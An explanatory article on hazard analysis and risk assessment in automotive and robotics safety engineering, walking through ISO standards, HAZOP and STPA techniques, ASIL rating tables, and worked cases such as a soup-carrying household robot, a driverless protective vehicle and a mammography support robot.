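# Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and its scaling problem in embodied AI

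## What hazard analysis and risk assessment is

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a team of engineers decides early in a machine's development what the machine could do wrong, in which circumstances that would hurt someone, how serious each case is, and what the design must prevent. The name comes from the car industry, where safety engineers hold workshops to go through combinations of faults and traffic situations one by one. The resulting tables can be long. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 entries from industrial projects, all about a single malfunction (a car producing unrequested drive force) in varying weather, road layouts and speeds.

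Engineers now have to do the same work for embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle, and especially for robots that take spoken or written instructions.

### From a hot bowl to a scald

Safety engineers give a few everyday words fixed meanings, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out in *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of its general machinery standard. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the state in which place, timing and cause together put a person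 within the hazard's reach.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole chain from hazard to harm with a home robot that has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. The hazard is the soup, which is hot enough to burn for the whole trip. While the robot crosses an empty kitchen, there is a hazard but no hazardous situation. The situation becomes hazardous once the child is playing within reach of a spill. The child then darts sideways into the robot's path, and the robot makes an emergency stop, as it should. The bowl stops with the gripper, but the soup keeps moving and spills over the rim onto the child, and the resulting scald is the harm.

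In this story, the emergency stop, which engineers would normally count on to protect people, spills the soup. The robot never touches the child and no part of it has broken, so a team that looked only for collisions, or only for broken parts, would miss the case.

The same hazard can pose different risks in different settings. The same hot soup poses almost no risk in a flat where the only resident is sitting at the table, but considerable risk in a house with two toddlers. Designers can lower the risk at several points in the chain, and ISO groups the measures into three kinds. Inherently safe design removes or reduces the hazard, for example by giving the robot a closed container. Safeguarding protects people from hazards that designers cannot reasonably remove, for example with a sensor that keeps the robot from setting off while a child is in the room. Information for use, such as a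 warning in the manual, is the last resort. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk.

The machinery and automotive standards define "hazardous event" differently. In the machinery draft, it is an event that can cause harm, in this case the hard braking. In ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, it is a hazard combined with an operational situation, meaning the circumstances in which people are using the machine, such as place, speed, weather and who is nearby. ISO 26262 also defines "hazard" more narrowly, since it must stem from malfunctioning behaviour of the system. An automotive engineer would record "robot spills hot liquid" as the hazard and "robot spills hot liquid while a child stands next to it" as the hazardous event. The team rates this combination. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*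 (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) uses "hazardous scenario" instead, on the grounds that "event" is too ambiguous because it can mean a moment or a stretch of time, but "hazardous event" remains the common term.

### What goes in, what comes out, and when

The input to a HARA is the item definition, a document that defines the system being analysed, its functions and its limits. In ISO 26262, an "item" is a system, or a group of systems, that carries out a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The output is a set of safety goals, which are top-level requirements that the design must prevent a hazardous event or limit its effects. Each goal has a rating for how strictly developers must work to meet it. For cars, this is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

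Companies normally keep their analyses confidential, so the one that Stolte and colleagues published in full is unusually useful. It covers a driverless protective vehicle that follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways. The item definition allowed the vehicle to drive itself only on hard shoulders and on acceleration and deceleration lanes, at 10 km/h with a tolerance of 2 km/h. The vehicle had a manual mode, a safe halt, and two modes for following, one at about 90 metres and one at about 10 metres. The analysis produced safety goals such as preventing the vehicle from crossing the hard shoulder markings and from exceeding its maximum speed. A less predictable goal was that the vehicle must display its current operating mode correctly, because a wrong display could end with the vehicle moving into the right-hand lane of the motorway, among traffic at full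 speed.

A comparable item definition for a soup-carrying robot might specify that it carries one open container of up to a litre, on level floors, at walking pace, between kitchen and dining table. A safety goal would be that the robot must not spill hot liquid on a person. This goal doesn't give developers anything to build or test, so they derive functional safety requirements from it, which state what the system must do but not how to build it. One requirement that Chen and colleagues derive for the soup robot limits how hard it may brake when it is carrying something hot and is at risk of a collision.

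HARA is part of the car industry's concept phase, which comes before hardware and software design. Part 3 of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles*, 2018) covers this phase and includes three activities: the item definition, the HARA, and the functional safety concept, in which the team turns safety goals into functional safety requirements. Later parts cover system, hardware and software development.

Those later stages depend on the results. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply, as the introduction to Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) explains, so a rating that is too low removes obligations from everyone downstream, and one that is too high can make a product unaffordable. Before the hard-shoulder vehicle project began, experts from the consortium had discussed how much effort the control logic and the human-machine interface would take, and the HARA showed that their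 estimate was too low. An omission is worse than a wrong rating, because a hazardous event that nobody thinks of yields no safety goal, hence no requirement, and probably no test that would reveal the gap. Stolte and colleagues saw this danger in their own work, which relied mostly on the participants' experience, and they warned that using expert knowledge alone could lead to missed scenarios and so to unsafe systems. Although their vehicle did very little and moved at the pace of a jogger, the contributors agreed that it had been hard to take every relevant aspect into account.

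### The standards, and two names for the same work

Four standards recur in the literature on this subject.

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It does not cover whether a system that works as designed is good enough ("nominal performance" in the standard).

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses that question. It covers harm that occurs without a fault, as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The soup accident is closer to this kind of harm than to a malfunction.

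ISO 12100 is the general standard for all machinery, and more specific machine standards build on it. It covers harm to people but not to pets, property or the environment, although ISO notes that the same process would work for those too. The standard is under revision, and the German standards body DIN lists the newest draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), whose public enquiry ran until 14 September 2026.

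Of the four standards, ISO 13482 is the closest fit for the robot with the soup. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its successor, which ISO's *Robotics* page lists as a final draft awaiting approval, covers service robots in personal and commercial use but excludes industrial and medical robots. According to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ISO 13482 addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

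"HARA" is the automotive name. Machinery standards call the corresponding work risk assessment, and in ISO 12100 it consists of specifying the limits of the machine, identifying the hazards, estimating the risk of each and judging whether the designers must reduce it further. The main difference in layout is that a machinery team sets the limits as the first step of the assessment, whereas a car team receives them in the item definition. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses another name, hazard identification and risk assessment (HIRA), and under that heading refers to both the HARA of ISO 26262 and the hazard clause of ISO 21448. Researchers on embodied AI, including Chen and colleagues, use the automotive term for robots, even when the standard they want to satisfy is ISO 13482.

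### How a robot turns a sentence into motion

The machinery draft defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application", as in a press, a dishwasher or a welding arm. The manufacturer decides what the machine does, programs its motions and writes a manual, and the intended use is any use that agrees with the manual. Designers also have to allow for misuse that they can readily predict, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part. Intended use and predictable misuse are both defined relative to a purpose that the manufacturer fixed in advance.

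An instruction-following robot works differently. Suppose its owner says, "Take the soup to Anna." Tsai and colleagues describe the usual stages in a robot with separate modules. A perception function finds a bowl, a table and two people in the camera images and other sensor data. A second function keeps track of relevant facts about the robot and its surroundings, such as whether the gripper is empty and the door is open. A task planner then proposes going to the counter, grasping the bowl, driving to the table and setting the bowl down. Motion planning and control turn each step into motor commands. As the robot moves and the scene changes, the sensors deliver new data and the stages repeat.

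In many recent systems the planner is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that generates text. It can choose from a set of skills, such as grasping and navigating, or write a short program for the robot to run. Obi and colleagues point out that most such planners produce a plan for any command and fail to sort hazardous or defective commands from the rest.

Another design removes most of the separate stages. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs robot actions directly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) explains that the model treats control as predicting the next token, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a sentence. Tokens are the small units into which such models divide text and, in this case, images. Engineers have no written plan to check before the robot acts, unless they add a component that produces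 one.

With either design, the robot can interpret the sentence correctly and still move unsafely. Tsai and colleagues use the example of a household robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog, where the safety requirement is that the robot not spill the drink on anyone. The robot's rule may cover people but omit the dog, or the observation behind its decision may be a few seconds out of date. Even if the rule and the observation are both right, the floor may be more slippery than the motion planner assumed. Passing a safety check at one stage therefore shows only that the action satisfied a particular rule, given the evidence used at that moment.

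These are difficulties for any autonomous machine, including the hard-shoulder vehicle. A household robot differs in that its owner specifies the function at the moment of use. The owner might say "take the soup to Anna", "get the cat down from the shelf" or "clean the oven while I'm out", and the manufacturer wrote down none of these tasks. A system can take instructions in words and still have functions that can be listed in advance. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies HARA to SimLingo, a driving system that responds to user instructions, and begins in the classical way, by defining the system's functions and listing how each could malfunction. This is possible because a car mostly drives, whatever its passenger says, whereas a general-purpose robot with hands has no single main task.

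ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report that accompanies ISO 12100, explains how to consider machine-learning systems in a risk assessment if they are designed to act within specific limits. According to its abstract in the AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021) entry, the report excludes machinery whose AI is designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. Drafts of the revised ISO 12100 require designers to consider the self-evolving behaviour of AI when they identify hazards, but designers must still begin by determining the limits of the machine.

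For a robot that takes free-form instructions, a team can list the motors, the sensors and perhaps the basic skills, but not the tasks. The tasks determine whether the gripper holds a sponge or a pan of boiling water, and who is standing next to it. HARA starts from a list, so it is unclear how to apply it when the tasks cannot be listed.

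## How a team finds the hazardous events

A HARA team finds hazardous events by working through a series of lists. It extracts the functions from the item definition, identifies how each could malfunction, decides which malfunctions are potential sources of harm, and combines the resulting hazards with the operational situations in which they could hurt someone. It then rates the combinations and writes the safety goals. Stolte and colleagues followed these six steps for the driverless protective vehicle and repeated them several times because they had overlooked some functions and defined others in contradictory ways on early passes.

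ISO 26262 requires a systematic search but lets the team choose the technique. It suggests brainstorming, checklists, records of past quality problems, field studies, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues considered these techniques for the hard-shoulder vehicle in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* and found little they could use. Classical FMEA needs a detailed design, which does not exist in the concept phase. The vehicle was the first of its kind, so there were no quality records or field data. Loose brainstorming and checklists seemed unlikely to cover the variety of situations on a motorway.

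*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's guide for developers of autonomous vehicles, lists the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as the two most commonly used techniques. A HAZOP team usually starts from functions, and an STPA team from control actions.

### From functions to safety goals

For the robot with the soup, a team might list five functions: find the bowl, grip it, carry it level, stop for people and set it down. The item definition is often ordinary prose, so someone has to pick the functions out by hand. Bagschik and colleagues organized this step by drawing a graph of the vehicle's skills, with arrows showing what each skill depends on. For example, selecting the relevant object depends on perceiving objects and perceiving the edges of the hard shoulder, since an object beyond the edge is not in the way.

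The team then derives malfunctions from the functions using HAZOP, a method chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team would take one flow in the plant and apply a set of guidewords to it, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". The standard set also includes "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". For the soup robot's grip, "less" means the bowl slips, "more" means it cracks, and "early" means the robot lets go before the bowl reaches the table. "Late" means the robot is still holding on when Anna has taken the bowl and started to pull. Some pairings of function and guideword make no sense, and the team strikes them out.

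Guidewords meant for fluids do not fit a vehicle that perceives and plans, so Bagschik and colleagues wrote three sets of their own, for perception, planning and action. The perception set contains "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". The planning set contains "not relevant", "relevant (object) not", "conflicting" and "physically not possible". The action set contains "absent", "wrong", "unattended", "too large" and "too small". They paired each guideword with a skill and one of its parameters. For example, combining "physically not possible" with the skill "plan trajectory" and the parameter "turn rate" gives a planned turn that the vehicle cannot make. Hawkins recommends these sets only as a starting point and notes that little guidance exists on adapting guidewords for autonomous driving, although the success of a HAZOP depends on how the team interprets them.

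A malfunction is a hazard if it can cause harm. Bagschik and colleagues use a scheme from the safety engineer Clifton Ericson, in which every hazard has three parts: something that can do damage, a mechanism that sets it off, and a target. For a road vehicle, the damaging element is kinetic energy, and the targets are cyclists, pedestrians and people in vehicles. For the soup robot on this errand, the damaging element is heat. Designers can eliminate a hazard by removing any one of its three parts.

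Next the team lists the operational situations and decides how finely to divide them. Bagschik and colleagues kept the divisions coarse. They classed weather, road curvature and the width of the hard shoulder as either "valid" or "invalid". The shoulder ahead could be empty, hold a solid object such as a car, or hold a vulnerable one, meaning a person or an animal. Coarse divisions saved work, but they also wanted to avoid underrating hazards. The more detail a scene contains, the rarer it is, and rare scenes get more lenient ratings, so a team that divides its situations finely enough can make almost any danger look negligible.

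The team combines the lists to get the hazardous events. In one of Bagschik and colleagues' examples, the vehicle is following its leader at 10 km/h between a solid line and turf, and fails to take into account a vulnerable object on the hard shoulder. Under ISO 26262, the team must ignore any safety mechanism that the designers intend to add. A team working on the soup robot would therefore have to assess a spill as if the planned spill detector did not exist, because the analysis is meant to establish whether the robot needs one.

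Each hazardous event then gets a safety goal, such as "unintended acceleration must be prevented", and many events usually share one.

### The hard-shoulder vehicle, row by row

The protective vehicle had one narrow task, following a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder, and four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drove it. It started in Safe Halt, passed through that mode when changing between the two driverless driving modes, and returned to it after leaving its permitted limits. In Follow Mode, it kept its distance from the maintenance vehicle and used its own sensors to stay between the lane markings. The markings helped less where a slip road joined or left the motorway, so there the vehicle moved closer to the maintenance vehicle and switched to Coupled Mode, in which it steered mainly by motion data that the maintenance vehicle sent by radio.

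Stolte and colleagues reduced the work further by analysing only the control logic for driverless operation. They treated the engine, brakes, steering and sensors as connected parts that would inherit requirements from it. But in the planned design, the control logic always had access to the brakes and steering, so a fault in it could lock the wheels while a human was driving the truck to a work site at up to 90 km/h. The team therefore had to include manual driving in the analysis, and four of the 17 safety goals concern it.

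The published table has 59 rows, each with an operating mode, a function, a malfunction, a scenario with its consequence, the ratings with reasons, and a safety goal. In one row, the vehicle is in Safe Halt on a slope, with nobody in the cab, and switches to Manual Mode by mistake. It starts to roll and drifts into the right-hand lane, where a convoy of trucks is passing. The first truck swerves around the vehicle, but the second clips it because the first was blocking the view. The next row has the same malfunction with cars in place of the convoy. The drivers can see the vehicle and have a better chance of avoiding it, but a collision would be worse. The team listed the two scenarios separately because their ratings differ, and the same pair recurs throughout the table.

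Fourteen rows are marked "No Hazard". If the vehicle in Safe Halt fails to switch to another mode when it should, it stays where it is. If it drives out of radio range in Follow Mode, it goes into Safe Halt and stops on the hard shoulder with its warning device on. The second entry is correct only if the switch to Safe Halt works. The table has separate rows for a failed switch, but none for losing radio contact and failing to stop at the same time. Bagschik and colleagues also excluded multiple failures, in line with ISO 26262, and expected the number of events to rise significantly if analysts considered two failures at once.

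The remaining 45 rows lead to the 17 goals. The numbering reflects how untidy the work was. The row numbers have gaps where the team removed entries. The goal of keeping the anti-lock function working belongs with goal 4, on unintended anti-lock braking, but it is number 16 because the team thought of it only in a later round.

Stolte and colleagues describe two ways a round could change the analysis. In the first, which they call item refinement, the team changes the vehicle's function, usually by narrowing it. For example, the vehicle was originally meant to drive around obstacles by moving into the right-hand lane of the motorway. The consortium dropped this manoeuvre during the analysis because it was too difficult for the project's resources. That removed every hazardous event in which a slow, empty truck deliberately pulled out into motorway traffic.

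In safety refinement, the team keeps the function the same and divides a hazardous event more precisely. An early goal was that the vehicle must not cross the hard shoulder markings, so the sensors, control logic and actuators all had to meet strict requirements. The team then separated steering errors within the specified angle from errors beyond it, up to full lock. If the steering angle was limited, the vehicle would drift into the traffic lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The team therefore gave the strictest rating to a new goal of enforcing that limit and relaxed the requirements on the other parts. The developers could meet strict requirements far more easily for one simple limit than for a camera system.

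For the same vehicle, Bagschik and colleagues instead used a database to generate every combination of items from their lists. The lists covered 37 malfunctions of 16 functions, and 145 scenes, of which they classed 108 as relevant. The database applied simple rules to remove impossible or irrelevant events, and experts judged the rest.

| Operating mode | Events generated | Left after filtering | Judged hazardous |
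|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |

Much of the filtering was easy because half of the events in each driverless mode had the vehicle travelling at 80 km/h, which it does only with a driver. People read the remaining 1,462 events and judged 750 of them hazardous. The expert meetings produced only 59 rows, but the gap is smaller than it looks because many of the generated events lead to the same hazard. The width of the road, for example, makes no difference to a fault in acceleration. Bagschik and colleagues suggest merging such events into classes, but add that it would be difficult to prove that no hazardous event had been lost.

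### Who is on the team, and when it can stop

The project consortium included the truck maker MAN, three suppliers of brakes and steering, two universities, the road authority of the state of Hesse and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Researchers at Technische Universität Braunschweig developed the HARA in group meetings with experts from the industrial partners. The contributors' experience ranged from one year to more than ten. The mix of employers affected the analysis. For example, the team recorded the experience of Bosch Automotive Steering as its reason for treating full steering lock as uncontrollable.

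A team cannot calculate whether it has found every hazardous event. Stolte and colleagues had experts challenge each event in turn, a procedure comparable to one proposed by the safety researcher Rolf Johansson. If the experts find no further event that would lead to a new safety goal, the list is probably complete. The aFAS team (the project's German abbreviation) also checked whether another event under an existing goal would require a stricter rating, because a complete set of goals is of little use if some of the ratings are too low.

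This is a sensible stopping rule, since a team does not need every event so long as it has every goal. But a team may also stop because it has run out of ideas while hazards remain. Generating the combinations by machine keeps the team from forgetting a pairing, but not from leaving a malfunction or a type of scene off the lists. Bagschik and colleagues conceded that they could not prove completeness and knew of no measure for it. They planned to check their hazards by comparing them with those that a team of experts had found.

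Stolte and colleagues expected that analysts would need supporting methods and tools for systems with more functions than theirs. They also expected that item definitions would need a more formal notation than prose so that no function was overlooked. They concluded that conventional HARA has limited suitability for automated vehicles without human supervision, especially future ones with a wider range of functions.

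### Starting from control actions

STPA, developed by the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, is the main alternative to HAZOP. Analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, which can include people, and show the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. They then ask when each command could be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for the causes, such as a delayed sensor signal or an operator with a wrong idea of what the machine is doing.

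One of the soup robot's commands is "brake". If the robot does not give the command, it runs into the child. If it gives the command at full force with an open bowl in its gripper, the soup spills. An analyst using STPA routinely finds the second case, because one of the standard questions is whether giving a command could be unsafe. A HAZOP team could also find it by considering "more" braking, but only if the team was willing to treat an emergency stop that worked as designed as a deviation. The main benefit STPA adds is that analysts can find accidents in which every part has done what its designers intended.

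Bagschik, Stolte and Maurer tried the technique on the hard-shoulder vehicle in *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory applied to an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. They listed six accidents and eight hazards. Two of the hazards were driverless operation in forbidden weather and driverless operation on a hard shoulder that is too narrow. The published HARA table mentions neither, and covers them at most indirectly, in rows where the vehicle exceeds its limits and fails to go into Safe Halt.

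With STPA, they still had to list situations, because steering or accelerating is hazardous only in certain contexts. They defined these contexts by combining four operating modes, three states of motion, three kinds of road and three possibilities for obstacles. This gave 108 combinations, which they revised to 36, with another 72 for changes of operating mode. (The HAZOP study also has 108 relevant scenes, but they are a different set.) They remarked that in complex surroundings analysts would need a valid way to simplify the context before they could assess control actions.

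Analysing even a single, well-defined feature can give a team a lot to read. Hawkins describes a 2018 study, commissioned by the US government, that applied both techniques to automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Applying seven HAZOP guidewords to 24 functions gave 113 malfunctions, while STPA gave more than 1,000 causal factors. These totals count different things, since one malfunction can have many causes, so they do not show that STPA finds more hazards. Hawkins considers the search for causes the hardest part of STPA, because it relies heavily on the analysts' knowledge and has no systematic method.

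### A robot waiter and everything else in the room

Robot researchers had a different problem with guidewords. In 2011 a group at Bristol Robotics Laboratory set out to analyse a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch a drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group broke this job into tasks and subtasks and went through them in six sessions. Their guidewords came from SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant of HAZOP that treats each task as a service. A service can be missing ("omission"), unwanted ("commission"), early, late or wrong in value.

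The team had simplified the job in advance. The robot worked on one floor, the drinks stood in known places on the bar, and the cups had lids. They also assumed that no drink would be hot enough to need special handling. That was reasonable for a design study, but it excluded the soup accident from the analysis.

The sessions produced useful requirements, such as a proximity sensor on the arm to keep it from hitting the bar. But the discussion kept drifting away from the guidewords. The team could not judge what would happen if the robot crossed the room too fast without knowing whether it might hit a chair, which would fall over, or a child, who could be seriously injured. The guidewords applied to the robot's own tasks, and the only outside objects that came up were those involved in serving drinks. Dogramadzi and colleagues saw the same gap in other researchers' published work. For instance,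 an analysis of a robot that helps people to stand and walk included no hazards from unrelated things in the room. The researchers worried that a neat, finished-looking set of guidewords could lead a manufacturer to believe that an assessment was complete when it was not.

From this they distinguished mission tasks, which the robot must do for its job, from non-mission tasks, which it must do to avoid causing trouble in the place where it works. Fetching the drink is a mission task, and getting around a puddle or a dropped toy is a non-mission task. A factory machine has hardly any non-mission tasks, because engineers fence off its surroundings or leave a person in charge. The team came to think that non-mission tasks might make up the great majority of an autonomous robot's tasks.

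Their answer was environmental survey hazard analysis, which analysts carry out before the usual search for internal failures. Instead of functions, they list what is in the robot's surroundings, under three headings:

- Environmental features are parts of the setting itself, such as kinds of area, floor surfaces, doors and stairs, and conditions such as light and temperature.
- Obstacles and simple objects have no purposes of their own. Analysts sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and sort the volumes by whether they are fixed, movable or moving.
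- Agents move with a purpose, and include automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

For each entry, the analysts record how the robot would interact with it, how the interaction could fail, what the consequences would be, and which safety measure would help. The categories are deliberately abstract because nobody can list every object that might turn up in a café. Every object has some shape and either moves or does not, so anything the robot meets should fit somewhere. The analysts use an "other features" heading as a reminder to keep looking for anything the categories miss.

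The most complete trial was a student's master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. Its list covered a much wider range of dangers than the waiter sessions had produced, including spilt marbles, fire sprinklers, full-height mirrors, guide dogs, people on stretchers and children playing with the robot. The worksheet entry for stairs described a wheeled robot that fails to detect them and falls, with proposed measures ranging from a gate at the top to a sensor pointing at the floor.

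The evidence for the method is thin, however. The student compiled the list by brainstorming, without surveying a care home. The other trials were workshop exercises. One group of four worked on the waiter for less than two hours, needed the researchers' help to complete the survey, and did not consider one column of the worksheet. The analysis of a search-and-rescue robot was difficult because none of the researchers knew enough about rescue work. Analysts can also miss hazards even when their set of categories is complete. The category "humans" covers both a seated guest and a toddler about to run sideways, but analysts could list the guest and overlook the toddler.

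### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a much more thorough analysis with a far more tightly defined subject. It studies MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation. The robot must touch patients to support them, so the usual protective measures of keeping a distance or stopping on contact are of limited use.

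The team first set out the procedure as a flow diagram. Radiographers and radiologists contributed their knowledge of clinical practice, roboticists explained what the arms could do, and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association described the physical and psychological difficulties that patients might face. The diagram has eight main steps: start the system, identify the stage of the examination, determine the patient's posture, plan the arm movement, position the arms, make fine adjustments, take the X-ray and release the patient. Between the steps are decision points, such as whether the patient is all right.

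Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied the SHARD guidewords to each step and decision, leaving out pairings that added nothing, such as "early" and "late" for some purely logical decisions. The resulting table lists at least 75 deviations, each with possible causes, effects, means of detection, a design recommendation and a hazard level from "High" down to "Annoyance". An "early" X-ray is taken before the patient and the arms are still, which wastes a dose of radiation. In a "commission" deviation of the release step, the arms let go while the patient is leaning on them. Both are rated "High", while a slow start-up is rated "Annoyance".

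For STPA, the team focused on the people, treating the radiographer and the patient as controllers and asking which of their actions could be unsafe at each step. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking the safety margins, or accept a posture reading before the patient has settled. A patient might move during the scan or not report pain. The team also identified seven common errors that could occur at any step, including forgetting a step, misreading a status display, acting too early or too late, and trusting the automation too much. The unsafe actions were concentrated in the steps for determining the posture and positioning the arms.

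Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the system was doing, rather than from broken components. In response, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has assented and the radiographer has confirmed. Another makes the system wait for a minimum period after any change of posture. Three of the additions came from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both. This is decent evidence that the techniques complement each other, although the team had deliberately divided the work between them. Stefanakos and colleagues based the analysis on a modelled procedure and expert judgement, so it is not yet known how well the hazards match those in a working clinic.

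The Bristol and mammography analyses both take the robot's job as given. Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted to keep the mission from biasing the survey, but found in the trials that analysts needed to know roughly what the robot was for to decide which surroundings to consider. They expected the method to support a claim of having taken all reasonable steps only for fairly simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. The mammography team held much more constant: the order of the steps, the three X-ray views, the equipment in the room, and a trained radiographer supervising throughout. Because their diagram already specified what had to happen before an exposure, the analysts could ask whether one might come too early.

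## How a team rates the risks, and how far experts agree

Under ISO 26262, the team gives every hazardous event three ratings to decide how much effort it deserves. Severity is how bad the injuries could be, exposure is how common the operational situation is, and controllability is how well the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. None of the three covers how likely the fault is. When rating "unintended braking in a convoy", the team estimates how often the truck drives in a convoy and assumes the braking happens.

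The classes below follow the 2011 edition of the standard, as quoted in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
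| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid it |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Both S2 and S3 include life-threatening injuries. Sphinx-Needs' *HARA*, a demonstration page for documentation software, separates them by whether the victim would probably survive (S2) or might well not (S3).

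The team then looks up the ASIL. QM stands for quality management, and means that the developer's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
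| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table amounts to adding the three class numbers. If none of them is zero, a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower is QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM and only one is D. If any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL. For example, the team for the hard-shoulder vehicle considered the truck accelerating by itself while someone is driving it in a convoy. They rated this S3 and E4, but C0 because the truck is so sluggish that the driver has time to brake. The total of 7 would otherwise give A, but the zero makes the result QM.

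Adding the classes makes sense if each step stands for roughly the same factor, just as adding exponents multiplies the underlying numbers. Controllability fits this fairly well, since up to one person in 100 fails to avoid the harm at C1 and up to one in ten at C2. Exposure fits less well, because the step from a few times a year to once a month is a factor of perhaps four, while the step from once a month to almost every drive can be a factor of thirty or more. For severity, the standard refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which only ranks injuries from 1 to 6, so it can't be used to calculate how many times worse S3 is than S2.

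In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects that such ranks can be put in order but not meaningfully added. One example uses an American military standard that also combines classes of severity and frequency. Under this standard, a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour gets a lower rating than a leak of ten pounds once a week, although the smaller leak loses more than 50 pounds a week. The ASIL table uses different classes, but it could also reverse the order of two risks that lie at opposite ends of their classes.

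### One braking fault, three levels

Stolte and colleagues give a reason for each rating in their table, so readers can check the ratings themselves. In the first row, a driver is taking the truck to a work site in a convoy at up to 90 km/h. The control logic wrongly switches to Safe Halt, the truck brakes at 4 m/s², and the vehicle behind runs into it. The team rated severity S2 because the people behind would be wearing seat belts and would brake instinctively, so the collision would happen at medium speed. They rated exposure E4 because every deployment includes this drive.

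For controllability, they assumed a gap of 35 metres, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², and noted that speeding and tailgating are common on German motorways. If both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h, the driver behind closes the gap by about 14 metres before the speeds match, so a driver 35 metres back can stop safely but a tailgater ten metres back cannot. C2 is therefore reasonable, because it allows for up to one driver in ten failing to avoid harm. The ratings S2, E4 and C2 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

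In another row, the truck brakes with maximum force. The team kept the same severity and exposure but raised controllability to C3. The arithmetic supports that rating, because a driver behind who brakes as hard as the truck needs a gap of 37.5 metres and has only 35. The sum is now 9, which gives C. In a third row, the anti-lock function is also missing, so the wheels lock and the truck leaves its lane. That raises the severity to S3, the sum to 10 and the result to D.

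Because the ratings are added, a higher rating on one scale can also offset a lower one on another. For the truck rolling slowly off the hard shoulder, the team rated a collision with another truck S2 and C2, and a collision with a car S3 and C1, so both events received a B.

An error of two classes in one rating can move an event from the middle of the scale to the top. In one of the industrial cases that Wu and colleagues collected, a car slowing down at a junction at 40 km/h produces unrequested drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event S3 and E4, and chose C1 because the distance gave the driver a realistic chance to react. Those ratings make it ASIL B. With C3, which one language model chose, the same event is ASIL D.

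### Moving the strictest requirement to a simpler part

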